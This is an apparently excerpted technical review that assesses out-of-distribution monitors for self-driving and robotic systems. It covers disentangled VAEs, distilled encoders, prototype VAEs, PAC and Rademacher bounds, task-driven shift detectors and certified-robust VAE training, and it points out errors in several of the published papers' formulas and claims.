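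The largest gap the search found was 0.0018. With three rain levels in equal numbers, H(f) is about 1.58 bits, so in a perfectly disentangled code the best dimension would carry 1.58 bits more information about the rain level than the second-best. A gap of 0.0018 corresponds to a difference of about 0.003 bits. On this measure, the "partially disentangled" code is almost completely entangled.

To select dimensions for their alarms, the researchers calculated how much each dimension's penalty changed from one image to the next, averaged this over each scene, and measured how much the averages varied between the scenes of a partition. Dimension 2 varied most in the rain partition, with a variance of 0.09, so they used it for a rain alarm, but it also had a variance of 0.07 in the brightness partition. Dimension 25, which they used for a brightness alarm, was more selective, with 0.16 for brightness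 and 0.06 for rain. They also combined the leading dimensions from both partitions into a general alarm that uses 5 of the 30, with people deciding how many to keep.

While the car drives, the general alarm averages the penalty over its five dimensions and turns the result into p-values and a martingale, much as the earlier monitors did with reconstruction error. The rain and brightness alarms do the same with one dimension each. If only the general alarm goes off, the cause should be something other than rain or brightness.

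This worked in the example runs. When the precipitation setting jumped from 40 to 60, only the general and rain alarms went off. A jump in brightness set off the general and brightness alarms, and a jump in both factors set off all three. On a new road with familiar weather, only the general alarm went off.

The results were less clear over 20 runs of each scene. The general alarm reached an F1 score of 96.98%, where F1 = 2PR/(P + R) combines precision P and recall R. On the new road, however, the system's reported precision was only 46% when recognising that neither rain nor brightness was responsible. A pair of conventional detectors, one trained for each factor, scored roughly 1% on this task because both raised alarms on the new road. The 46% is an improvement, but it is far too low for a car that uses the answer to choose its next controller.

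It is also uncertain what the 46% measures. The paper describes precision and recall correctly in words but swaps their formulas. It calculates precision by dividing the true positives by the sum of true positives and misses, and recall by dividing them by the sum of true positives and false alarms. The swap does not affect F1, which treats the two alike. However, the 46% may really be a recall, and the paper's "minimum sensitivity", which it defines as the lowest recall for any factor, may really be a precision. The difference could be large. For example, a detector that finds 50 of 100 rainy images and raises no false alarms has a recall of 50%, but the swapped formula gives 100%.

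Minimum sensitivity is the main evidence that disentanglement helped. The table compares three of the researchers' detectors, each with 30 latent dimensions.

| β | How they chose β | Dimensions used by the alarm | F1 | "Minimum sensitivity" | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Mutual information gap | 5 | 96.98% | 96% | 74 ms |
| 1.0 | ELBO | 5 | 95.83% | 63% | 75 ms |
| 1.0 | ELBO | 30 | 85.89% | 73% | 379 ms |

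With β = 1, the network is an ordinary VAE. Using 5 dimensions instead of all 30 raised its F1 by about ten points, and searching for a disentangled code added only about one more. Nearly all of the improvement in detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore came from ignoring uninformative dimensions. The jump from 63% to 96% suggests that disentanglement may still have made the detector respond more evenly to rain and brightness, but a certifier would need the counts recalculated with the right formulas before relying on that result.

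The car in these tests drove at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. The alarm came an average of 12.6 frames, or about one second, after the change. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than 13 metres in that time.

Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried the method on nuImages, a collection of real street photographs, with traffic and pedestrian density as the factors. The best mutual information gap was 0.0006, a third of the figure from the simulator. The test used 30 familiar images and 70 unfamiliar ones, most of which had no pedestrians. The general alarm flagged 65 of the 70, and the pedestrian alarm flagged all but the first nine. These results are encouraging for real photographs, but 100 images are very few, and the researchers call the evaluation preliminary. They struggled to find enough suitable scenes because real photographs rarely come in series where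 only one factor changes. The labels were also too coarse, so a person had to set thresholds to form the partitions.

### A smaller encoder for a small computer

A monitor that explains its alarms has to share the vehicle's computer with the network it watches. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, tried to shrink the encoder without losing the meaning of its dimensions. They used distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". (The guarantees in the title are statistical bounds on the training losses.)

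Plain distillation could mix the factors again, so the researchers added two constraints for each factor. Adaptability requires that when rain changes, information about the change passes from the teacher to the student's rain dimension. Isolation requires that the change doesn't spread to the student's other dimensions. Training needs groups of images that share a factor's value, such as the same amount of rain, but it doesn't need the value itself. The method can preserve a readable code but not create one, because it assumes that the teacher is already at least partly disentangled.

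The factors were rain and background. The training images came from two CARLA towns in light or medium rain, so heavy rain, dry weather and a third town were unfamiliar. The teacher's AUC was 97% for rain and 88% for background. The student, with half the neurons in each layer removed, scored around 86% and 80%. For rain, the share of wrongly ordered pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images therefore grew from about 3 in 100 to about 14 in 100, though Rahiminasab and colleagues describe the performance as preserved.

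The rain figures may not measure the detection of rain alone. According to the paper, each test set contained equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. For the 2,592 rain images, the published counts split equally only if every image from the third town counts as unfamiliar, including those with light or medium rain. If they were counted that way, the test treated a rain alarm as correct even when it was responding to the new town, and disentanglement is supposed to keep those two factors separate. The counts for the background test do not raise this doubt.

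On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, the student took 54.33 milliseconds per image and used 4.37 megabytes of memory, compared with 131.83 milliseconds and 12.4 megabytes for the teacher. Both ran on the main processor because another network might occupy the graphics chip. The student would still be slightly too slow for a loop running 20 times a second, which allows 50 milliseconds per image.

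### Prototypes on the railway

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, has tested an approach that doesn't need the individual dimensions to mean anything. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) describes a VAE that is both classifier and monitor. For each class, it learns a prototype, a point in the space of codes that represents a typical member. The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype, and the decoder can turn the prototype into a picture for people to inspect.

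The probability of class k depends only on the distances d from the image's code to the nearest prototype of each class. With the settings the researchers used,

P(k) = exp(−(d_k/2)²) / Σ exp(−(d_j/2)²)

where the sum runs over all classes j. An image at distance 2 from the "person" prototype and 4 from the "train" prototype is a person with a probability of about 95%. Rotating the whole code, prototypes included, changes none of these distances, so the rotation argument does no harm here. The class labels provide the supervision that Locatello and colleagues found necessary.

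A familiar image should have a code near a prototype and a small reconstruction error. The monitor puts both measures on a common scale and uses the larger one as its score. The two measures conflict during training. If the network pulled all codes for people onto one point, the distances would be very clear, but the decoder would produce the same picture for every person. The researchers therefore made the pull weak close to the prototype and stronger further out, which keeps the codes in a region around the prototype without collapsing them onto one point.

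The test images came from a camera on a commuter train in ordinary operation. A program cut out possible objects and people checked the results, which yielded 8,351 images of people, 8,340 of trains and 5,001 of "non-objects" that the program had cut out by mistake. The VAE was trained on images of people and trains and had to recognise the non-objects as unfamiliar. Its AUC was 87.9% or 88.8%, depending on the distance measure, which placed it among the two best of the methods compared. It distinguished people from trains with an accuracy of about 99.5%.

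When decoded, images of stations and other regular structures often looked like trains, and plain backgrounds looked like people. An engineer who sees this learns something specific about the network's mistakes and could collect more background images to correct them.

The railway data suited the method, as Orglmeister and colleagues acknowledge. The camera always looked from the same angle, and weather and lighting varied little. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was only 48.8%, while most competing methods reached about 77%. On CIFAR-10, which is also more varied than the railway data, the prototypes were harder to recognise as pictures. A camera on a bus in city traffic would record far more variety than this train camera did, so both the monitor and its explanations could be much worse there.

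### The value of an explanation to a certifier

None of these methods connects the weights to requirements. "Dimension 2 follows rain" is an experimental finding about one trained network. Retraining with another seed could shift the encoding of rain to dimension 11 or spread it over four dimensions. Prototypes have the same limitation, though their pictures make a change easy to notice.

The explanations help engineers trace failures, but only to factors that someone chose in advance. Alarms for rain and brightness can't identify fog or a dirty lens, and at best they rule out rain and brightness. Since unfamiliarity hardly predicted the planner's failures in Advani and colleagues' driving data, even an accurate account of what was unfamiliar could lead engineers to the wrong cause.

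If the vehicle acts on an explanation, the explanation needs its own safety requirement. Suppose a bus's rain alarm goes off and the bus switches to radar, but the real problem is an unfamiliar junction that the radar-based controller handles no better. Given an alarm without a reason, the bus might have stopped instead. A certifier should therefore ask for real-road test results that show how often each alarm went off for each true cause.

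Cars already carry rain and light sensors, which are a simpler way to measure rain and brightness and which engineers can assess with conventional methods. A readable code would be more useful for factors that no ordinary sensor measures, such as an unfamiliar street layout, but the published results for those are weaker, with 46% on the new road and an AUC of about 80% for background in the compressed encoder.

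The most convincing use is in development, where a decoded prototype or a responsive dimension can lead an engineer to a gap in the training data. A wrong explanation then wastes the engineer's time but endangers nobody. In an assurance case, this work would support the claim that the developers searched for hazards systematically, but not a claim about how often the monitor fails.

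## Statistical bounds on the error of a trained model

Any claim about how often a monitor fails has to rest on a sample, because nobody can test every input. Statistical learning theory provides probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds, which have the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error is below ε". Here δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". Several groups have derived PAC bounds for VAEs, monitors and controllers. These bounds look similar but limit very different quantities, and one of them does not limit the quantity it is presented as limiting.

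### Confidence and error

Suppose a monitor passes 300 independent tests without an error. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. In general, N tests without an error support the bound

ε = 1 − δ^(1/N)

The confidence level accounts for luck in which tests are drawn. If many testers each ran 300 randomly drawn tests on a monitor with a true error rate of exactly 1%, about one in twenty would see no errors and wrongly pass the monitor.

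The calculation requires tests that are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. The second condition is a problem for a monitor, because its purpose is to detect when inputs no longer come from that distribution.

Bounds are much harder to get from the training data, because training selects a network that fits those data. A classic result covers a learner that picks one of H possible networks and makes no errors on its N training examples:

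N ≥ (1/ε)(ln H + ln(1/δ))

A small network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. Guaranteeing an error below 1% would then require about 2.2 billion training examples. More refined bounds replace ln H with a measure of how freely training could fit the data, or how far it moved the weights.

### A density threshold and sampled codes

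In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran try to bound the probability that a VAE monitor mistakes an unfamiliar input for a familiar one. They seek an ε such that, with confidence 1 − δ, this probability is below ε, a guarantee that would be very useful to a certifier.

One monitor uses a VAE with 16 latent dimensions, trained on 1,600 images of one stretch of dry, bright road in the CARLA driving simulator. Any rain, a brightness below 0.5 or a different road counted as unfamiliar. The monitor measures how densely the latent codes of known familiar images lie around the code of a new image, and rejects the new image if that density is below a threshold. The threshold comes from the densities at the codes of 200 familiar images. The share of familiar inputs that the monitor may reject was set at β = 0.0275. Since 0.0275 × 200 = 5.5,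 which was rounded down to 5, the threshold is the fifth-lowest density.

To compute the bound, a program draws N random codes from the distribution that the VAE has learned, without using any camera images, and counts the r codes that the monitor rejects. With L = ln(1/δ), the formula is

ε = (1/N) · [r(1 − β) + L + √(L² + 2r(1 − β)L)]

Apart from the factor (1 − β), this follows from the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts. If each code is rejected with probability ε, the expected number of rejections is εN. The chance of seeing εN − √(2εNL) rejections or fewer is at most δ. Setting εN − √(2εNL) equal to r and solving for εN gives r + L + √(L² + 2rL).

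In one trial, N was 100,000, δ was 10⁻⁶, and the monitor rejected 4,301 codes. Then L = 13.82 and r(1 − β) = 4,182.7. The square root is 340.2, the bracketed sum is 4,536.8, and ε is 4.54%. The published table lists 4.57%, and its values for four of the five other trials with the same δ also differ slightly from the formula's results.

| Codes drawn, N | Share rejected, r/N | ε as published | ε from the formula | ε without (1 − β) |
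|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.00% | 41.41% | 36.7% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.50% | 10.09% | 9.50% | 9.67% |
| 10,000 | 4.36% | 5.59% | 5.47% | 5.60% |
| 100,000 | 4.30% | 4.57% | 4.54% | 4.66% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.32% | 4.33% | 4.31% | 4.43% |

In the last row, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.31% on a rate that was 4.32% in a million samples. A valid upper bound with 99.9999% confidence can't lie below the observed rate. The error comes from the factor (1 − β). Prashant and Easwaran argue that a share β of the rejections are mistakes by the threshold, so they discount r accordingly. But β is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor may reject, not the share of its rejections that are mistaken. As N grows, the other terms become negligible and the bound approaches (1 − β) · r/N, which is 2.75% lower than the observed rate. At a rejection rate of about 4.3%, the bound drops below the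 observed rate at roughly 850,000 codes. The version to use is the one without the factor, which Prashant and Easwaran say is also valid.

### False alarms in place of misses

The larger problem is that all N codes come from the VAE's own familiar distribution, so any rejected code is a false alarm and r/N estimates the false-alarm rate. The procedure includes no unfamiliar inputs, so it can't measure the miss rate.

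For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses every unfamiliar input. It rejects none of 100,000 sampled codes, so r = 0 and the formula gives ε = 2L/N, or about 0.03%. Under the paper's interpretation of ε, this monitor would miss fewer than 3 in 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that always raises an alarm misses none, but r = N gives it an ε of about 99%.

Prashant and Easwaran confuse three different rates. Their stated goal is the monitor's miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. Their first formula instead describes the share of accepted inputs that are unfamiliar, and their algorithm estimates the false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs the monitor rejects. Knowing one of these rates doesn't determine the others. Suppose a monitor sees 9,900 familiar images and 100 unfamiliar ones, rejects 426 of the familiar images and accepts 50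 of the unfamiliar ones. Its miss rate is 50%, its false-alarm rate is 4.3%, and 50 of the 9,524 images it accepts, or 0.5%, are unfamiliar.

One also cannot assume that unfamiliar images will get codes in sparse regions. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018) reports that when a real robot car drove in an unfamiliar building, most of its images had codes that were unlikely for training images. However, the codes rarely had values that no training image had used, and the decoder had learned to turn such codes into reasonable familiar images.

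Even as a bound on false alarms, the result applies to sampled codes, not camera images. Prashant and Easwaran acknowledge that it is difficult to guarantee how well the latent distribution represents the training set. Their threshold should reject about 2 to 3% of familiar images, but it rejected 4.3% of the sampled codes. Chance could explain part of the difference, since 200 calibration images determine the threshold only roughly. They also took the calibration images from the VAE's training set, which breaks the exchangeability that conformal calibration requires. The 99.9999% confidence does not account for any of these problems. It comes from drawing more synthetic codes, which takes almost no effort, while the number of real calibration images stays at 200.

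The paper's checks could not have exposed the problem. They compare ε with r/N in samples from the VAE, and the formula without the factor (1 − β) always passes because it adds positive terms to r. In 500 trials at δ = 0.25, the observed rate exceeded the bound in 3.8% of cases, and at δ = 0.01 it never did. The researchers generated images with rain, low light and other roads, but their tables contain no detection results for those images.

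### Rademacher bounds for the small encoder

Rahiminasab and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity to analyze the compressed encoder that they trained to imitate a larger one. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of networks can fit noise. The calculation assigns each of m training images a random sign, +1 or −1, and finds the network in the family whose outputs correlate best with the signs. If some network correlates strongly whatever the signs are, the family is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data, and a low training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on new images.

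The bounds limit the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new images from the same distribution. One applies to the main loss, which is capped at 1 and measures how much the small encoder's codes differ from the large one's. Two more apply to the losses that keep the factors separate. None of them covers missed rain or false rain alarms.

The proof assumes that the images are independent, although they come from drives through simulated towns, where neighbouring frames look alike. It also requires that the teacher be partly disentangled and that replacing one training image would barely change either encoder. Rahiminasab and colleagues say that this stability generally holds when a model is adequately trained and its settings are well tuned, but a certifier would want it tested.

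Their bound on the gap is

2χκΔ(1 + ν + Δ/D)^D · √(8.7d/m) + (B + 2κωm) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

Here χ bounds the size of an input image, Δ bounds how far training moved the weights, 1 + ν bounds the strength of each layer at the start of training, and B bounds the loss. The network has D layers and d weights, κ is the sensitivity of the loss, and ω is the assumed effect of replacing one training image.

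The paper lists a value for each of these, so anyone can calculate the bound. The strength term is 4,899 + 15,920/7, or about 7,173. Raising it to the seventh power, once for each layer, gives about 10²⁷. With 3,000 images, 1.14 million weights and the other listed values, the bound is about 10³⁷. The loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is true but doesn't narrow the range of possible losses.

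Rahiminasab and colleagues show that the complexity falls as the number of images, m, grows, and call it "well defined". But it falls only with the square root of m, so bringing the first part of the bound down to 1 would take around 10⁷⁸ images. The encoder may well behave much better than the bound, which is calculated as if every layer could amplify a change by the maximum amount at once. But then the evidence for the encoder comes entirely from its AUC in tests and not from the theorem.

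### PAC-Bayes bounds and reconstruction guarantees

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far training moved the network from a starting point. The developer chooses a distribution P₀ over possible weights before seeing the data, and training produces a new distribution P. For a cost between 0 and 1 and m independent examples, one standard version states that, with confidence 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

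Here the KL divergence compares distributions over weights instead of over codes. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a divergence of 100 adds 0.07 to the training loss. A divergence of 5,000 adds 0.50, which makes the bound nearly useless. Developers can tighten the bound by choosing a good P₀, as long as they do so without using the same examples.

Mbacke, Clerc and Germain applied PAC-Bayes theory to VAEs in *Statistical guarantees for variational autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian theory*. The natural loss to bound is the reconstruction error on new data from the training distribution. A low upper bound on this error could help show that the VAE hasn't merely memorised its training images, and so won't raise false alarms on ordinary new ones. It would not limit how often the VAE misses unfamiliar images, because that depends on the reconstruction error for those images. Cai and Koutsoukos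 likewise warn that a monitor's networks may have a different error on unfamiliar inputs than in testing.

Related results exist for the Wasserstein autoencoder, a close relative of the VAE that measures the distance between distributions differently. Chakrabarty and Das (2021), in *Statistical Regeneration Guarantees of the Wasserstein Autoencoder with Latent Space Consistency*, prove guarantees that its codes match the chosen prior and that it can regenerate the input distribution. *A Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Autoencoders for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2024) calculates how fast the errors in matching and regeneration shrink as the amount of data grows. For simplicity, its derivation sets the optimisation error to zero, which assumes that training finds the best possible network. Developers cannot check this assumption, because the training loss has many minima.

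The bounds also shrink slowly as the number of training examples, n, grows. One bound on the squared distance between the codes and the prior is proportional to n^(−1/(2 + q)), ignoring logarithms, where q is at least the number of latent dimensions divided by the smoothness of the decoder. With 16 latent dimensions and a smoothness of 1, the exponent is at best −1/18, so halving the bound would take at least 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times as much data.

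### Transition estimation for trained controllers

A monitor can also check what happens after the controller acts. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) does this for controllers that learn by trial and error. It uses conditional VAEs that take the machine's current state as a label and learn to reconstruct the next state. If a car's brakes have worn, it slows less than it did in training, and the VAE should reconstruct the new state badly even if every camera image looks normal.

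Their monitor uses five such VAEs. After training, a program records their reconstruction errors in the training environment. The threshold is set so that a fraction δ of these errors fall below it, which is 5% for δ = 0.05. The alarm goes off when all five VAEs have errors at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues say this guarantees that the monitor detects unfamiliar transitions at a rate of 1 − δ, or 95% for δ = 0.05.

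The calibration data again contain only familiar transitions. For a single VAE, the threshold ensures that about 95% of familiar transitions have errors large enough to trigger an alarm. If unfamiliar transitions never reconstruct better than familiar ones, at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions will also trigger it. The detection guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about unfamiliar data, and similar assumptions have failed when VAEs trained on photographs were given images of house numbers. The threshold also produces a false-alarm rate of about 95%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate makes the false-alarm rate high.

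They use five VAEs to reduce false alarms. If the five errors were independent, the familiar alarm rate would fall to 0.95⁵, or 77%. But requiring all five to agree can also reduce correct alarms, and then the 95% guarantee no longer follows.

The experiments used four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each task had 2,000 episodes, half of them unchanged. In the rest, the researchers altered physical parameters such as gravity or randomly disturbed the controller's actions. The monitor's overall AUC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875 and was higher than that of the four competing methods on every task. For altered parameters alone, it fell to 0.696 on the pendulum. Prashant and colleagues report no detection rate at a chosen δ, so readers cannot compare the promised 95% with what the monitor achieved.

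### Detecting shifts that harm the task

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that tests for evidence that the controller now performs worse, on average, than it did in the training distribution, rather than for unfamiliar inputs. The method doesn't depend on the controller's internal structure, so it could also test a controller that acts on a VAE's codes.

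Developers first train the controller with a PAC-Bayes bound on its expected cost. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs, with a cost of 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. From 500 simulated mugs, Farid and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 0.1 at δ = 0.01. With 99% confidence, then, the arm should fail on at most 10% of new mugs from the same distribution. (The bound as printed in their main theorem can't go below 0.14 for 500 mugs, even with no failures in training, so they presumably used a tighter version for this figure.)

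The robot then works in n new environments and records its average cost, c. The detector declares a harmful shift if

c − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > upper bound on the training cost

The square-root term allows for the chance that the n trials are unrepresentative. The false-alarm rate is at most δ + δ′, where δ covers the chance of unrepresentative training data and δ′ the chance of unrepresentative new trials. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04, the limit is 5%. For ten grasps the square-root term is 0.40, so an alarm requires an average cost above 0.50, which means at least six failures.

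A similar test in the other direction declares the environment safe if the cost is far enough below a lower bound on the training cost. The theorem also limits the rate at which the detector wrongly declares a harmful environment safe. This guarantee needs no sample of unfamiliar environments because the detector compares measured costs. If neither test gives a result, the detector returns "unknown", and the guarantee protects people only if the machine treats that result as an alarm.

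The detector may usually return "unknown" for a controller that already works well. If the upper bound on the training cost is 0.1, the lower bound can't exceed 0.1. Even if every grasp succeeded, the arm would need at least 161 grasps before the detector could classify the new environment as safe at the same 5% level.

When the arm received bowls instead of mugs, the detector reported a harmful shift after four bowls in simulation and three on the real robot. Farid and colleagues also trained a drone to avoid obstacles, with a penalty that rose as it came closer to them. In one test, they rearranged the obstacles but hardly changed the drone's penalty. Two standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6% of the resulting data sets as unfamiliar, while the task-driven detectors flagged 0.1%. The task-driven detectors also flagged a strong wind from a fan, which is invisible in the drone's depth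 images. With narrower gaps between real obstacles, however, ten flights did not produce enough evidence for an alarm.

The drawback is that the detector can respond only after the machine has incurred the cost. Dropping a few bowls is acceptable, but a driverless bus can't be allowed to fail to brake six times before its monitor detects a problem. Near misses could be used as the cost instead, as distance was for the drone. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting costs in advance as future work, but the guarantee would then have to cover prediction errors too.

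### Quantities that a safety requirement could cite

A requirement needs a quantity that testers can measure and that matters to passengers or patients. The encoder's loss doesn't meet the second condition, because it measures how closely a small network imitates a larger one, and no accident depends directly on that. Reconstruction error on familiar images has the same weakness.

A requirement could reasonably limit the monitor's false alarms to 1% of trips within the approved conditions. Testers would not need sampled codes to check this, because 300 independent trips without an alarm support the claim with 95% confidence. They would have to count trips rather than frames, since 300 consecutive frames at 20 per second cover only 15 seconds of one street.

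A miss rate can be cited as evidence for a requirement that specifies the condition to be detected. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor detected all 92 simulated runs in which the rain went outside the training range. If those runs were independent and were not used to choose the alarm settings, they support a miss rate below 3.2% with 95% confidence. That bound would apply to gradually increasing rain in the CARLA simulator, but not to fog or real rain. No sample can support a miss rate for unfamiliar inputs in general, because their distribution is unknown.

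The best candidate is the cost that Farid and colleagues bound, provided that it represents a hazardous failure such as not stopping in time. Testers can measure it for the complete braking system, including the monitor, so the measurement covers dangerous mistakes on familiar images and no longer penalizes harmless false alarms about novelty. However, the robot arm's bound of 10% would be far too high for brakes, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. The result would hold only for the mix of roads and weather in those approaches.

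## Formal verification against disturbed inputs

Formal verification tries to prove that a trained network's output stays within a given limit for every input in a given set. Unlike sampling-based bounds, such a proof needs no assumption about how often each input occurs in service. But the set needs a mathematical definition, and most work on neural networks uses one recorded input and everything close to it because that set is easy to define.

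### Small disturbances and their effects on VAEs

For an image x, the property to prove is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, the output error is at most B

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 0.1, independently of the others. The allowed changes include sensor noise, slight dimming and any pattern an attacker could design within this limit.

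The worst of these disturbances can badly distort a VAE's output. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs on small images and searched for the disturbances that damaged the reconstructions most. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, the mean squared error rose from 0.0023 to 0.0873, a factor of 38. On CIFAR-10 photographs, changes of at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, raised it from 0.0041 to 0.0801. Another kind of attack moves the input's code towards that of a different image, so the decoder produces the wrong picture.

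Xu and colleagues also attacked the VAE that estimates radio channels. When the attack could change the input by up to 15% of its average strength, the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimates fell from 17.79 to 5.35 decibels, so the error grew from about 2% of the signal's energy to 29%. With a limit of 20%, the ratio fell only to 14.32 decibels. Every disturbance allowed at 15% is also allowed at 20%, so the attack at 20% must have missed the more damaging disturbance found at 15%. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a network is safe.

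### Interval bounds on two neurons

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose x₁ is a pixel between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ is a pixel between 0.3 and 0.5. Two neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the output is y = h₁ − h₂. The smallest possible h₁ is 2(0.5) − 0.5 = 0.5, and the largest is 2(0.7) − 0.3 = 1.1. For h₂, the sum before the maximum lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The output therefore lies between 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0 = 1.1.

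This proves that y never exceeds 1.1, for infinitely many inputs at once. The lower bound is too low, because h₁ reaches 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.5, while h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.7. The true minimum of y is 0.5. If the requirement were y ≥ 0.4, the network would satisfy it, but the calculation would not prove it.

A verifier can then split the input range. For x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6, the same steps give y ≥ 0.4, and for x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, they give y ≥ 0.5. Together, these bounds prove the requirement. Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of pixels and neurons, and Xu and colleagues note that computing the exact worst case is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks.

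### Certified training when the code is random

A VAE is harder to verify because its encoder outputs a bell curve over codes for each image in the set, so the set produces infinitely many bell curves. Each curve also extends to infinity, so a bound on the decoder over all possible codes would usually be useless. The provable property therefore includes a probability: for every disturbed image, the reconstruction error is at most B in at least 95% of random draws of the code.

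The method that Xu and colleagues call CIVET (Certified Interval Variational Autoencoder Training) proves this as follows:

1. Interval bounds on the encoder give a range for each mean μ and each standard deviation σ.
2. A formula finds a box of codes that holds at least 95% of the probability for every bell curve in those ranges.
3. Interval bounds on the decoder give the largest error B for any code in the box.

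For any disturbed image, at least 95% of the sampled latent codes fall in the box, and no code in the box gives an error above B. Once the box is fixed, the decoder is an ordinary network with a set of inputs.

For example, one latent dimension might have a mean μ between −0.1 and 0.1 and a standard deviation σ between 0.9 and 1.1. Of the possible normal distributions, those with μ = ±0.1 and σ = 1.1 have the most probability outside a box centred on zero. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so a box extending 0.1 + 1.96 × 1.1 ≈ 2.26 on each side of zero holds at least 95% of each distribution. This box, [−2.26, 2.26], is slightly wider than necessary because it holds about 95.9% of the worst distributions. CIVET's formula accounts for both tails exactly and gives about [−2.17, 2.17].

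The box must be wider when the latent space has more dimensions. The VAE for handwritten digits had 32 latent dimensions, so the box must cover each one with a probability of 0.95^(1/32), or 99.84%, to cover all 32 together with a probability of 95%. With the same ranges for μ and σ, it would extend to about 3.49 on each side in every dimension.

CIVET also uses these bounds during training, adjusting both networks to reduce the worst-case error. It combines boxes covering 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability and gives the smallest the most weight, because widening a box loosens the bound more than it increases the probability covered. The table compares CIVET with ordinary training. All errors are mean squared errors averaged over 10,000 test images, and "certified" means the proven upper limit.

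| Images | ε | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, CIVET | Certified error, ordinary | Certified error, CIVET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.1426 | 0.0089 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.0023 | 0.0031 | 0.1884 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 | 0.0340 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0062 | 0.2098 | 0.0153 |

The improvement is large, and the bound in the first row is fairly tight. The best attack on that CIVET network reached an error of 0.0078, so the true worst case lies between 0.0078 and 0.0089. However, CIVET training also raised the error on undisturbed images by 17% to 51%. For the radio VAE with disturbances of up to 25%, the certified ratio rose from −2.35 to 13.88 decibels, while the ratio on clean inputs fell from 17.79 to 15.82. Training on CIFAR-10 with the larger disturbances took 296 minutes instead of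 45.

A certifier would still find the guarantee narrow. Each proof covers one test image and its close neighbours, so a new camera frame needs a new proof. The guarantee sets no limit on the remaining 5% of draws. It also covers only small disturbances. A black line painted on the road changes its pixels by far more than 3% of the brightness range, and heavy rain may too.

The certified error also differs from the error a monitor measures, because CIVET compares the reconstruction with the undisturbed image, while a monitor has only the disturbed one. Suppose the certified error for a digit is 0.0089, with ε = 0.1. The typical difference per pixel is the square root, about 0.094, and the disturbance can add another 0.1. The monitor's score could then reach 0.194² ≈ 0.038, which is 14 times the average clean error. An alarm threshold above 0.038 would rule out false alarms from such disturbances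 in at least 95% of draws, but CIVET's guarantee does not cover missed detections.

### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

An older approach builds the limit into the network. A function has Lipschitz constant M if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than M times that distance. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, train VAEs whose encoder and decoder have Lipschitz constants chosen in advance. They do this by limiting how much each layer can stretch distances. In a three-layer network with M = 5, the limit for each layer is the cube root of 5, about 1.71.

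Their guarantee states that if a disturbance is shorter than a certain margin, the reconstruction changes by at most r with a probability above P. With encoder constant b, decoder constant a and fixed standard deviations σ, one version of the margin is

√[(1 − P)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²] / b

where ‖σ‖ is the length of the list of standard deviations. The margin is the same for every image, including images nobody has tested, and engineers can calculate it before training. CIVET offers nothing comparable.

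The guarantee is weak, however. Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 and P = 0.5 in their experiments. With a = b = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the formula gives a margin of 0.22, or 0.008 per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The permitted change of 8 in the reconstruction corresponds to a mean squared difference of 8²/784 ≈ 0.082, almost as large as the error that the strongest attack caused in the ordinary VAE. The guarantee therefore allows severe damage to the reconstruction, and it holds only with a probability above one half.

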